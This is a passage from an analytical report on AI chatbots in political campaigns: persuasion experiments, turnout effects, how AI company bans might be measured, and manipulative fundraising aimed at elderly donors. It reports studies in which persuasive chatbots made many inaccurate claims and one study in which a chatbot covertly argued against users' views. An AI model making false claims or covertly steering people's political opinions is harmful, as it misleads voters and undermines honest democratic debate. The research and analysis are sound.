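The 0.43-point gain from personal data may understate what tailoring can do. Even the chatbots without a profile could respond to what participants typed, so the figure measures only what a profile adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal. But the profiles were unusually good, because participants had described their own opinions. A commercial voter file gets even a person's party wrong about a third of the time, so a campaign using one would probably gain less than 0.43 points.

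Anthropic's 2025 ban on using individual data to target messages therefore addressed one of the weaker sources of persuasion. The ban can still serve a purpose, because voters may object to a campaign studying their data even if the campaign gains little from it. But a company worried mainly about persuasion has more reason to restrict chatbots than segmented emails.

### Facts and accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values, and the instruction to give facts and evidence worked best. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasiveness, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions.

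*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence for this explanation. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems beat professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the humans could choose their topics and prepare. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI only if it had to write at human speed and length. The AI's main advantage seems to have been producing relevant information very quickly.

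Much of that information was wrong. In the Science experiments, 62% of the claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for an average chatbot in the experiments.

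The falsehoods don't appear to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims in a few minutes. Honest campaigns may therefore not have to give up much persuasion to be accurate.

It also means that a candidate can unintentionally break Anthropic's rule against false election claims. If she tells a chatbot to be as convincing as possible and support everything with evidence, it may well invent some of the evidence. Limiting the chatbot to the campaign's own material should help, and Tom Carroll told CBS News that Convos does this. But that also gives the chatbot fewer facts, and the Science experiments didn't test how persuasive such a chatbot would be.

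### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Most of these experiments concerned policies, on which many people have weak opinions. Voters are usually surer about candidates. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, chatbots argued for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment involved 2,306 people, who knew they were talking to an AI. The median conversation lasted about six minutes.

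CBS News reports that in conversations about policy, chatbots supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Chatbots supporting Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points toward him. The shifts reached 10 points in Canada and Poland, according to an AFP report in Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). About one in 25 American respondents changed how they said they would vote, as did one in ten in the other two countries. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

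These effects are larger than those of political advertising. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign ads moved a candidate's favorability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, that equals about 1.2 points out of 100. The ads changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and also found the models more persuasive than standard campaign ads. The most persuasive were the Claude models from Anthropic, the developer that now allows campaign chatbots, and the least persuasive was xAI's Grok. All four companies have released newer models since.

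Accuracy was a problem here too. Rand, who also worked on the Nature study, told AFP that most of the claims his team checked were accurate but that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. He thought the models were probably copying a pattern in their training data. A company that applied a rule against false claims equally might therefore block more messages from one side. Rand also pointed out, in a university release republished by AIhub as *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Such omissions are much harder for a developer to detect than false claims.

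### People who can ignore a text

Researchers recruited almost everyone in these experiments, usually for pay, whereas a voter who gets a campaign text has no reason to spend six minutes on it. Participants in the Nature study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the publisher's release, carried by Nature Asia (2025), says it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real politics.

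A campaign has to get a voter's attention before it can change her mind. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) argued that comparisons between chatbots and ordinary campaigning should count both steps. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that attention is a "critical bottleneck". The long, fact-filled conversations that worked best in their experiments may also be the hardest to get unpaid people to start.

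In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and a third had an ordinary chatbot that openly tried to persuade them in one conversation at the end.

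Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers could assign people to that conversation, which a campaign can't do. They concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies.

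Unlike the covert chatbot, an openly identified campaign announces its purpose in the first message. It can have the kind of conversation that moved people by 21 points, but only with those who choose to answer. Disclosing its purpose may also make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a British experiment in which a chatbot contacted people on behalf of a campaign for a policy. The chatbot was less persuasive when people were told that it was trying to persuade them.

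Such conversations can affect what people do as well as what they tell researchers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior, though again among people who had agreed to take part.

### The average over everyone texted

The reply rate makes it possible to estimate what a texting chatbot does to a whole list of voters. About 1.7% of the people whom Ace Parsi's congressional campaign texted had a conversation with its chatbot. If each of them moved 4 points, as Trump's supporters did in the Nature study, the average over everyone texted would be

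1.7% × 4 points = 0.068 points,

or about 0.07 points on a 100-point scale.

This assumes that text conversations are as persuasive as conversations in a paid study, and that people who answer campaign texts are as open to persuasion as paid participants. Either assumption could be too high or too low. Some people who answer already support the candidate, and others only want to complain. But Marty Santalucia of Vector told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who reply keep talking for at least an hour, much longer than the conversations in the study.

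Other reasonable assumptions give different averages:

| Assumption | Share who converse | Shift among them | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward Harris in the Nature study | 1.7% | 4 points | 0.07 points |
| Shift toward Trump in the same study | 1.7% | 2.3 points | 0.04 points |
| Shift toward Harris, a month later | 1.7% | 1.3 points | 0.02 points |
| Largest shift in Canada and Poland | 1.7% | 10 points | 0.17 points |
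| Every reply becomes a conversation, at the highest response rate Santalucia has reported | 10% | 4 points | 0.40 points |

The calculation also assumes that a text has no effect on people who don't answer it. That may be the weakest assumption, because many more people read messages than reply to them. In the Science experiments, reading a message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation (6.1 points against 9). At those rates, a message that 2.5% of recipients read carefully would shift average opinion as much as conversations with 1.7% of them. A one-way email might then achieve as much as a chatbot if its readers were as attentive as paid participants, but Kalla and Broockman's results for real campaign mail suggest that they aren't.

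Points on a support scale aren't votes, but the Nature study also asked about votes. For the small campaign with 30,000 phone numbers, Parsi's rate would produce about 520 conversations. If one person in 25 changed their intended vote,

520 ÷ 25 ≈ 21 votes,

or one for every 1,400 people texted. That is somewhat worse than Kalla and Broockman's best guess of one vote per 800 people for ordinary contact, although their figure counts, where possible, only people whom the campaign actually reached. If only a third of the effect survived until election day, about 7 votes would remain. Personal data would add very little to either number, since a 5% improvement on 21 votes is one vote.

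A shift of so few votes matters only in a very close race. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so 21 switches could reverse a result decided by 41 votes. Races that close are rare, and most are for local and state offices. The effect would be larger if the campaign texted in the last few days before the election, leaving opinions less time to drift back, or if its opponent had no chatbot. It might also be larger in a primary or on a ballot measure.

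Because texts are cheap, even a tiny effect could be worth paying for. The campaign's $900 bill for texts comes to about $43 for each of the 21 votes, not counting the vendor's charge for the chatbot. If only 7 votes lasted, each would cost about $129. If a party texted ten million people with the same results, it would change about 7,000 votes on the day of the conversations, though those votes would be spread over many races.

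Effects this small would also be nearly impossible to see in election results. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong effects in studies have not carried over to the real world, since nobody has found evidence of them there. But everything else that affects an election would hide a shift of 0.07 points, so the results would look the same whether a chatbot changed 21 votes or none. Simon's (2026) more cautious claim in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence, fits the evidence better. A campaign could measure the effect directly by choosing at random which voters on its list get the chatbot's texts, then having a separate organization survey everyone on the list, including those who never replied to the texts. But even a survey of 30,000 people would probably miss an effect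 this small.

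## Effects on turnout and on who can compete

Campaigns also contact their supporters to get them to vote. If a ban on AI assistance leads campaigns to contact fewer supporters, fewer may vote. Researchers study turnout with the same kind of field experiment they use for persuasion, but turnout is easier to measure because the voter file shows who voted.

### What each channel adds

In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen reanalyzed 240 American field experiments. They compared even-year general elections, when Americans elect Congress, with all other elections, such as primaries and local contests. Contact had 33% to 76% less effect on turnout in the even-year general elections, probably because people who skip a big election are hard to persuade to vote and other groups are already contacting them.

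Studies of canvassing and live calls usually report the effect on people who answered, while studies of mail and texts report the average over everyone on the list. To compare them, we have to multiply the first kind of figure by the share of people who answer. Mann and Haenschen put that share at 25% to 30% for canvassing, 10% to 12% for volunteer phone banks and 6% for professional call centers. For canvassing in a general election, this gives

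3.05 points × 25% to 30% = 0.76 to 0.92 points.

The table gives the gain in turnout for each channel, in percentage points, averaged over everyone on the list.

| Channel | General elections | Other elections |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | 0.76–0.92 | 1.15–1.37 |
| Calls by volunteers | 0.23–0.27 | 0.36–0.43 |
| Calls by paid callers | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Mail that applies social pressure | 1.38 | 2.45 |
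| Other mail | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Texts to strangers | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Texts to people who signed up | 0.68 | Too few experiments |

Many of these experiments are old, and only 18 of them tested texts. But a much larger experiment during the 2018 midterms had nearly the same result for texts to strangers. It covered 7.1 million people, and the texts raised turnout by 0.25 points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). Messages that only urged people to vote early led people to vote sooner but didn't increase turnout.

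Email does the least to raise turnout. In *Does Email Boost Turnout?*, Nickerson (2008) ran 13 experiments on 232,716 people and found no effect on registration or turnout, though one experiment lowered turnout. In *Email mobilization*, a political science professor emailed Florida voters the day before the 2016 election, and people assigned to get the email were 0.53 percentage points less likely to vote. The drop was about 2.2 points among Black voters and 1.0 among Latino voters. The researchers suspect that the message caused stress, though their design couldn't test this. The professor was also a stranger to the voters, so a candidate writing to her own subscribers might do better.

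Email works better when it makes a specific task easier. Bennion and Nickerson (2021) found that a link to an online registration system raised registration by 1.2 percentage points, twice as much as a link to a downloadable form.

### What cheaper contact could add

If the small campaign with 30,000 phone numbers texts all of them a reminder to vote, about 66 more people vote in a general election, or 174 in a local one, at the rates in the table. A ban on using assistants would reduce turnout by that much only if the campaign would send nothing without one, and it can write a reminder itself in ten minutes. An assistant therefore increases turnout only if its messages work better than that reminder or reach people who would otherwise get none.

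Tailoring the words doesn't seem to help much. VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* describes trials that appear to come from the same 2018 program as the large experiment. Adding the names of the candidates for governor in Texas and Florida made no detectable difference. In another trial, thanking people for being registered and reminding them that whether they vote is public record raised turnout by 0.50 points, compared with 0.11 for the standard message. But that wording was the same for everyone, so any campaign can use it without AI.

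Lower costs could matter more. The program hired over 1,000 paid texters and spent about $86 for each added vote. It raised turnout by an average of 0.26 percentage points, so it had to text about 385 people to add one vote. That came to about 22 cents per person, usually for three messages. If an assistant halved that cost, the same budget would bring in twice as many voters. The real saving would probably be smaller, because phone companies would still charge for delivery and the consent rules give campaigns a reason to keep a person sending each text.

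A chatbot might also raise turnout more than a reminder can. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The gains were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, who are the people turnout campaigns contact. Getting people to plan how they would act worked better than giving them facts about the issue, which worked least well, so asking a supporter when she will vote may be more useful than reciting the candidate's record. But signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, the participants were paid, and the experiments didn't measure turnout.

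The closest evidence on turnout comes from *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann 2020), which found that a reminder from Resistbot, a political chatbot, raised turnout among its users by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Resistbot paid Mann a small fee for the analysis but had no say over the paper. Its users had sought it out, and the message was a simple reminder with polling place information, so the increase may owe more to users' existing relationship with the chatbot than to conversation.

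Strangers are harder to engage. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk with a political chatbot and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation. When they offered $1 for talking, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad made at least two statements. Getting someone's attention cost about 70 times as much as the AI, and a better or cheaper model wouldn't change the cost of getting attention much.

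### Challengers and local candidates

Contact raises turnout most in local elections and primaries, where candidates also have the least help. Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 local Democratic candidates, 49% of whom said they had received only some, very little or none of the help they needed. The head of the Republican firm Push Digital Group said it now accepts clients it would once have turned down, because one employee can use AI to make a television ad in a few hours and the firm no longer has to charge $20,000 or $30,000 for it. He sells such ads, and they aren't mass texts, but his example shows how AI can bring professional work within a small campaign's budget.

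Time may matter more than money to a small campaign. Cook, who was challenging a Republican state representative, said that AI "frees you up to do a lot" and that he and his wife had knocked on 4,500 doors, according to ABC 17 News' *AI experimentation is high risk, high reward for low-profile political campaigns*. At the rates in the table, knocking on that many doors would add roughly 35 to 60 votes, depending on the election. The best argument that AI helps participation may be that it lets campaigns spend less time at a desk and more on the kind of contact that works. But campaigns can save time this way without permission to use AI for mass outreach, since OpenAI already lets them use its models for research, event logistics and speeches.

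A candidate's list also matters more than who writes the messages. Suppose an incumbent has 30,000 subscribers and a challenger has bought 30,000 numbers. Both use the same assistant to send the same reminder before a general election:

30,000 × 0.68% = 204 added voters for the incumbent

30,000 × 0.22% = 66 added voters for the challenger

The estimate for subscribers is imprecise, and the true effect could be as low as 0.05 points. Still, AI-written texts can't give the challenger years of contact with supporters.

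Larger political consulting firms also use AI more. In AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 61% of consultants at firms with more than 25 employees said their firm paid for enterprise or custom AI tools, compared with 14% at firms with five or fewer. About half of consultants at the larger firms and a third at the smallest had used AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. These figures cover consulting firms, not campaigns, but the best-funded campaigns can hire the best-equipped firms.

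Campaigns also need to know how to use the tools. Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) describes a test in which agencies made 15 ads with varying amounts of AI and showed them to 37,867 people. Ads made with AI sometimes matched the others, but AI didn't always save time or money. Teams with more AI expertise did better. Higher Ground Labs invests in Democratic campaign technology, so it had little reason to play down the savings.

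Election results are weak evidence of whether AI helps candidates win. GoodParty.org's page *Free tools for independent candidates* advertises that 63% of the candidates who use its platform win. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from that figure whether the tools helped, since unopposed candidates win too. Jason Palmer used AI avatars heavily while beating Joe Biden in American Samoa's 2024 Democratic primary, as The American Prospect reported. But *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) lists three other presidential candidates who tried chatbot versions of themselves, none of whom succeeded. OpenAI suspended two of those chatbots, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s, which returned on another company's model.

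A ban would probably hurt small campaigns more than those that can pay writers or build their own AI tools. But allowing the help may widen the gap in votes between large and small campaigns, because large campaigns have more people to contact and more staff who know how to use AI. No good evidence shows which effect is bigger.

The effect on the two parties is also uncertain. AAPC found that 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily in 2026, compared with 49% of Democratic consultants. Part of the gap comes from Democrats' choices. The Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Google's Gemini, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

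Survey results differ on which party relies more on ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's ban falls harder on one of them. In a survey of 68 campaign professionals that Campaigns & Elections reported, 74% of Republicans named ChatGPT as their most used tool, while 82% of Democrats named Claude. In AAPC's larger survey, 77% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans used ChatGPT.

### Voters whom campaigns skip

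Reminders raise turnout most among people who might otherwise not vote. In the 2018 trials, texts raised turnout among people who vote rarely or sometimes, but not among those with a turnout score of 70 to 80, who were already likely to vote. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (Hirvonen, Lassander and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Finland. A text reminder raised turnout among voters aged 18 to 29 by about 0.9 percentage points, with the largest effects among people who seldom voted but had a strong interest in voting. The reminder also affected turnout among other members of the recipients' households.

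These programs were nonpartisan, but a campaign wants to win, not to raise turnout in general. Suppose it texts 1,000 people who rarely vote and 2.5 more of them turn out. If 70% of the group supports the candidate, she gains 1.75 votes and her opponent gains 0.75, so her lead grows by one vote. At three cents a text, that costs $30. If only 52% support her, her lead grows by 0.1 votes, and adding a full vote to it would cost $300. If most of the group supports her opponent, the texts reduce her chance of winning.

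Cheap outreach gives a campaign reason to contact more people who rarely vote, as long as it thinks they are on its side. Better targeting would help it find those people and avoid everyone else. Infrequent voters whose choice both campaigns consider unpredictable might hear from neither, although the two campaigns could together reach most of the others.

Some people are hard to reach no matter how much a campaign spends. Before the 2024 election, Rhode Island moved 15,321 voters to its inactive list, and only 24% of them had given a phone number that could receive texts, according to *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*. Researchers can buy missing numbers from data brokers, as they did for Ohio, but these are often wrong. People who never registered aren't in the voter file at all. Ads may not solve that problem, since *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter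 Registration* (Unan, John and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in three experiments.

AI has more to offer voters who speak another language. Jackson and Harper list translation among its benefits for campaigns. A small campaign can pay somebody to translate one short text, but it can't answer the replies if nobody on staff speaks Vietnamese. A chatbot can, so a ban on chatbots may hurt these voters more than a ban on drafting. But the campaign also can't check what the chatbot tells them, and a wrong election date would be worse than no reply. It could reduce that risk by using the election office's translations for dates and voting rules.

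Researchers don't seem to have tested whether machine-translated outreach raises turnout. Campaigns also may not use it widely, since they would still have to find the right voters and consider them worth contacting.

### Fatigue and lost volunteers

More outreach can also make each message less effective. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns told NPR, as KERA News reported, that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, though she still thought it could help turnout. Most of the good experimental evidence on texts comes from 2018 or earlier, before political texting grew sharply in 2020, so we can't use it to measure how much their effect has changed.

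Opt-outs are probably a smaller problem than general fatigue with political texts. If 5% of the 30,000 people on the small campaign's list reply "stop" before the final reminder, the campaign loses about 3 of the 66 voters that reminder would have added. If everyone is so tired of political texts that the reminder works half as well, it loses 33. AI could add to this fatigue by helping candidates for minor offices, who now send few texts, send as many as everyone else.

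Another drawback could be that campaigns end up with fewer volunteers. In a general election, a call from a volunteer raises turnout by 2.28 percentage points among people who answer, compared with 0.74 for a call from a paid caller. Volunteers can also contact their friends. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* studied an app people used to text their own contacts before the 2018 midterms, and found that these messages raised turnout far more than impersonal ones usually do.

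A volunteer who knocks on 100 doors adds less than one vote, and a campaign could get the same result by texting about 400 strangers for $12. But the campaign would soon run out of numbers to text, and the volunteer might bring a friend along. Nobody seems to have studied whether chatbots replace volunteers or free them to knock on doors, as AI apparently did for Cook.

### How to measure a ban

No published study measures how an AI company's ban affects turnout or competition. The experiments described above compare contact with no contact, while a ban changes how a campaign contacts voters and how much that contact costs.

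A developer that bans this use could run the missing study by lifting the ban for some races. Suppose a lottery picked 200 of 400 participating state legislative and local races, and every candidate in those 200 could use the assistant for mass outreach at the normal price. Including every candidate would avoid favoring one of them, and researchers could still compare how challengers did against incumbents in the two groups of races. They would also record how many people each campaign contacted, how many of those people had rarely voted before, which languages the campaign used, and how many volunteers took part. They would need to ask campaigns still under the ban which other AI tools they used, since a ban that is easy to get around may have no effect.

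This design would work well for contact and staff time but poorly for turnout. If turnout varies between similar districts by about 3 percentage points for unrelated reasons, comparing 200 races with 200 others could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more. Texting every voter in a district would probably raise turnout by less than that.

To measure the effect on turnout, the researchers would have to randomize voters within campaigns. Fifty campaigns with 30,000 phone numbers each could send AI-assisted outreach to half of their lists and whatever they would have sent without AI to the other half. With 1.5 million voters, the study could detect a difference of about 0.2 percentage points. AI's added effect might be smaller than that, because a plain reminder that anyone can write raises turnout by only about 0.2 points in a general election.

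## Fundraising emails and texts

A campaign learns within a day or so how much a fundraising email raised, so AI's effect on fundraising is easier to measure than its effect on votes. Some of the harm can also be measured in money, because federal records list who gave, how often and how much. Most of the evidence of harm concerns messages that people wrote without AI, for senders who used their real names.

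### How digital fundraising works

The purpose of a fundraising email is to get the reader to a donation page, and campaigns test which wording does that best. Suppose a campaign has 30,000 subscribers. It sends one subject line to 3,000 of them and another to a different 3,000, chosen at random. The first brings in $175 and the second $300, so staff send the second to the remaining 24,000. If the test results hold, that choice is worth

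24,000 × ($300 − $175) ÷ 3,000 = $1,000.

If the average gift was $25, the test compared 12 gifts with 7, a difference that could easily be luck. A national campaign with millions of addresses gets far more reliable results. But a campaign of any size that chooses its messages only by how much money they raise will send false alarms if false alarms raise more.

Sending more messages usually pays. The *2025 Benchmarks Infographic* (2025) reports that nonprofits raised an average of $76 for every 1,000 fundraising messages they delivered. At that rate, one message to 30,000 people raises $2,280. If the fifth email in a week raised only a tenth as much, it would still bring in $228 and cost almost nothing to send. A text that raised $228 would lose money, because sending it to 30,000 people at three cents each costs $900. A donor who is sick of appeals may also stop giving to everyone, so the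 sender bears only part of the loss.

Deadlines give readers a reason to donate now. Some are invented, but others are real, because federal campaigns report their totals on fixed dates and candidates want a high total before the reporting period ends.

Some campaigns promise that other donors will match each gift. In WORLD's *Cutting through campaign spam*, a strategist named Perry, who wrote campaign email headlines for the consulting company Prosper Group, called promises such as a "10-to-1 match" "nonsense". The arithmetic supports him. Campaigns & Elections' *Democrats Reckon With Digital Fundraising Tactics Ahead of 2026* describes a text offering an "800% MATCH". Taken literally, this offer would add $120 to a $15 gift, so 1,000 such gifts would require $120,000 from the matching donors. Federal law lets one person give a candidate at most $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle, so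 a candidate for Congress who made this promise would need at least 35 people ready to give the maximum.

Recurring gifts can raise more than one-time gifts and let a campaign plan its budget. In the nonprofit figures, the average one-time gift was $126 and the average monthly gift $24, so a monthly donor has given more by the sixth month. But some donation pages have the monthly box already ticked, and donors who don't notice are signed up. *Behind CNN’s investigation on deceptive political fundraising* describes this practice, along with "upsells" that double or triple a gift with one click. Both ActBlue, which processes most Democratic online donations, and its Republican counterpart WinRed offered these features in 2024.

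### What AI has changed

The most cited figures come from Tech for Campaigns, a Democratic-aligned nonprofit that ran two rounds of tests in Virginia in 2023. In July it sent an email for 16 campaigns in two versions, one that staff wrote alone and one they wrote with Google's Bard. From late September to election day it repeated the test with ChatGPT, using 25 emails across four state legislative campaigns. Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024) reported that the Bard versions raised 3.5 times as much per hour of work as the versions staff wrote alone, and the ChatGPT versions 4.4 times as much. A person reviewed and edited every AI-assisted email.

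Those ratios can rise even if donors give no more. If an email takes staff three and a half hours and raises $700, it earns $200 per hour. If AI cuts the work to one hour and the email still raises $700, it earns $700 per hour, or 3.5 times as much. Axios doesn't give the totals for each version, so the gain may have come entirely from saved time.

The group later made a more modest claim, reported by The American Prospect, that drafting time fell by a third. If emails drafted in two-thirds of the time raised the same amount, they raised 1.5 times as much per hour of drafting. The later figure is probably a better guide because it covers ordinary use, while the 2023 tests were small and run by the group itself.

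Other Democratic fundraisers had reservations about the tools in 2024. Fiona Cahill of Assemble the Agency called AI "a great assist" but said it sometimes "makes things up that didn't happen", according to Campaigns & Elections' *Don’t Worry Donors, Fundraising Email Remains a Human Pursuit*. She also said it misread instructions for coding an email so often that she could do it faster herself. Audrey Glaser of the firm Middle Seat hadn't found a tool worth its price. Models have improved a great deal since, but any email that nobody checks could still contain an invented fact.

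By 2025 some vendors were promising to help campaigns send fewer messages, rather than write them faster. Grassroots Analytics, a fundraising technology firm, bought Quiller, an AI tool best known for drafting fundraising emails. One of its executives described the goal as "sending less to raise more" in Campaigns & Elections' *Can AI Help Fundraisers Create Deeper Connections With Donors?* The idea is to use data about each donor to predict who is likely to give and what they care about, and to message only those people.

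This could spare donors some annoyance, but the company offered no results, and making messages easier to write encourages campaigns to send more of them. Campaigns can also cut back on messages without using AI. EMILY's List, a Democratic-aligned PAC (a political action committee, which raises money to spend on elections), began offering to send fewer appeals to people who pledge at least $15 a month.

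Donors outside politics have given money through a fundraiser they knew was a machine. Givzey says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* that its AI avatar, which texts and emails donors, raised $2 million for 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025. That is an average of $40,000 per institution, and some of those donors would presumably have given anyway.

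### The donation experiment

A controlled experiment can separate the gifts an appeal causes from those people would have made anyway. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, the last of the four in which AI beat debaters and canvassers. The 2,888 online participants each received a £1 bonus on top of their pay for taking part. Each had a text conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. They could then donate any part of the £1 to Save the Children.

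The canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. They earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The June version of the paper described AI as nearly three times as effective, and the current version says more than three times. That ratio compares the money each added, not the total people gave. If people gave 30 pence after a neutral chat, the totals would be about 51 and 37 pence, a ratio of 1.4. The threefold ratio is also imprecise, since the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7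 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is much more certain.

Several things limit what this means for campaigns. Participants could give away at most £1, from money they had just received, while AppcoUK's real donors to the charity had given about £36.50 on average. Canvassers normally work face to face, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage. Political candidates also face more opposition than Save the Children does. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave, which gives campaigns little reason to expect repeat donations from either approach.

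The experiment also tested conversations, with a median length of ten minutes, and a fundraising email is not a conversation. The closest thing in politics is a chatbot that texts possible donors, and most people never answer one. If 30,000 texts led to 520 conversations, as they would at the rate Ace Parsi's campaign achieved, then to cover the $900 cost of the texts each conversation would have to raise

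$900 ÷ 520 ≈ $1.73.

That seems achievable among past donors and less so among strangers, but an experiment with a £1 limit can't settle it.

The instructions to Claude may be the most useful part for an honest campaign. A message can raise money by explaining what a gift pays for, without inventing an emergency. At three cents a text, a candidate could truthfully write that $15 pays for 500 texts to voters. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of appeal against a fake deadline in a real campaign.

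### Harm from named senders

Campaigns refined their pressure tactics long before they had AI assistants. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* examined over 300,000 emails from the 2020 cycle, collected at different locations in the United States. A comparison of the versions received showed that senders were using tests to refine manipulative subject lines. The paper also found that the emails could contain further deception, such as misleading claims about matched donations, and argued that people with little digital experience are harmed most.

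For a 2024 investigation of how fundraising messages can affect older donors, CNN searched federal records for the most frequent small donors and contacted more than 300 elderly ones or their families. One man with dementia had given $449,000 through WinRed, and his son had recovered about $151,000 of it, according to Being Patient's *DONATE NOW*. Another donor, 81-year-old Richard Benjamin, believed he was in personal contact with Donald Trump and told his children that Trump had invited him to a reception at Mar-a-Lago, according to Longreads' *How Elderly Dementia Patients Are Unwittingly Fueling Political Campaigns* (2024).

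CNN looked for extreme cases, so its reporting doesn't show how common they are. As a rough comparison between the parties, the Federal Trade Commission received 803 complaints about WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, and 120 about ActBlue, the Democratic one, from January 2022 through June 2024. The reporters told Wolf that Republican messages tended to be more aggressive and misleading, though some Democrats used similar tactics. Marjorie Taylor Greene's campaign asked in an email, "Have you abandoned me?", and one Trump campaign donation page showed a "NEW FRIEND REQUEST" from the president.

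In *Hook and Squeeze* (2026), the political scientist Adam Bonica matched federal donation records to a voter file to estimate donors' ages. He identified 145 Democratic-aligned groups that he calls "spam PACs", which rely on high-volume appeals and spend much of the proceeds on more appeals. About 138,000 people, with an average age of 75, had each given to these PACs at least 100 times since 2017. Together they supplied almost half of the $1.4 billion the PACs raised, an average of about $5,000 each.

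Bonica's numbers don't show that these donors are "captive", as he calls them. A hundred gifts in nine years is about one a month, and a person who knowingly set up a monthly donation could reach that total. The most extreme cases are harder to explain this way. A 91-year-old woman in a senior living facility in Indianapolis gave more than 25,000 times, totaling over $250,000.

Lawyers for Mothership Strategies, a leading fundraising firm, replied that older Americans are more politically engaged and have more money to give. That explains some of the gap, but the median donor to any candidate in 2020 was 59. Lawyers for the Democratic Party's House and Senate campaign committees said the committees don't target the elderly and lack the data to do so. Bonica, who doesn't accuse them of targeting, argues that a campaign can send a frightening message to everyone and still raise most of the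 money from the people least able to judge it.

Much of the money pays for more fundraising. Bonica examined a network of PACs connected to the Progressive Turnout Project, which raised more than $390 million through 2025. About $20 million went to candidates or independent spending supporting them, and about $100 million went to field and turnout work. He estimated that 64 cents of every dollar went to fundraising. The group's lawyers gave a lower figure of $177 million, or about 45 cents of every dollar, mainly because the group counts many Facebook ads as organizing.

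Bonica's earlier article *The Mothership Vortex* (2025) gave a much starker figure for a related network. At most $11 million (1.6%) of the $678 million the network raised from individuals reached candidates and party committees. That figure leaves out canvassing and other work that may have helped candidates indirectly, so the later accounting is fairer.

PACs are separate from candidates' own campaigns. A donor who gives to a candidate knows where the money goes first, but the campaign may then pay much of it to outside firms. Jordan Wood's Senate campaign in Maine raised nearly $4 million before he withdrew in 2025, and paid more than $2 million to a firm for fundraising and consulting. About 20% of Democratic congressional candidates hire the high-volume firms that the PACs use. These candidates raised $570 million from the frequent donors, compared with $37 million for all the others.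 Some of that difference may be because better-known candidates hire bigger firms.

Sender disclosure would have done little to help most of these donors, because a donor who knows which campaign is writing still can't tell whether the midnight deadline is real. Richard Benjamin could see Trump's name on the messages, and the name was part of what misled him.

### A ban on fundraising copy or rules against tactics

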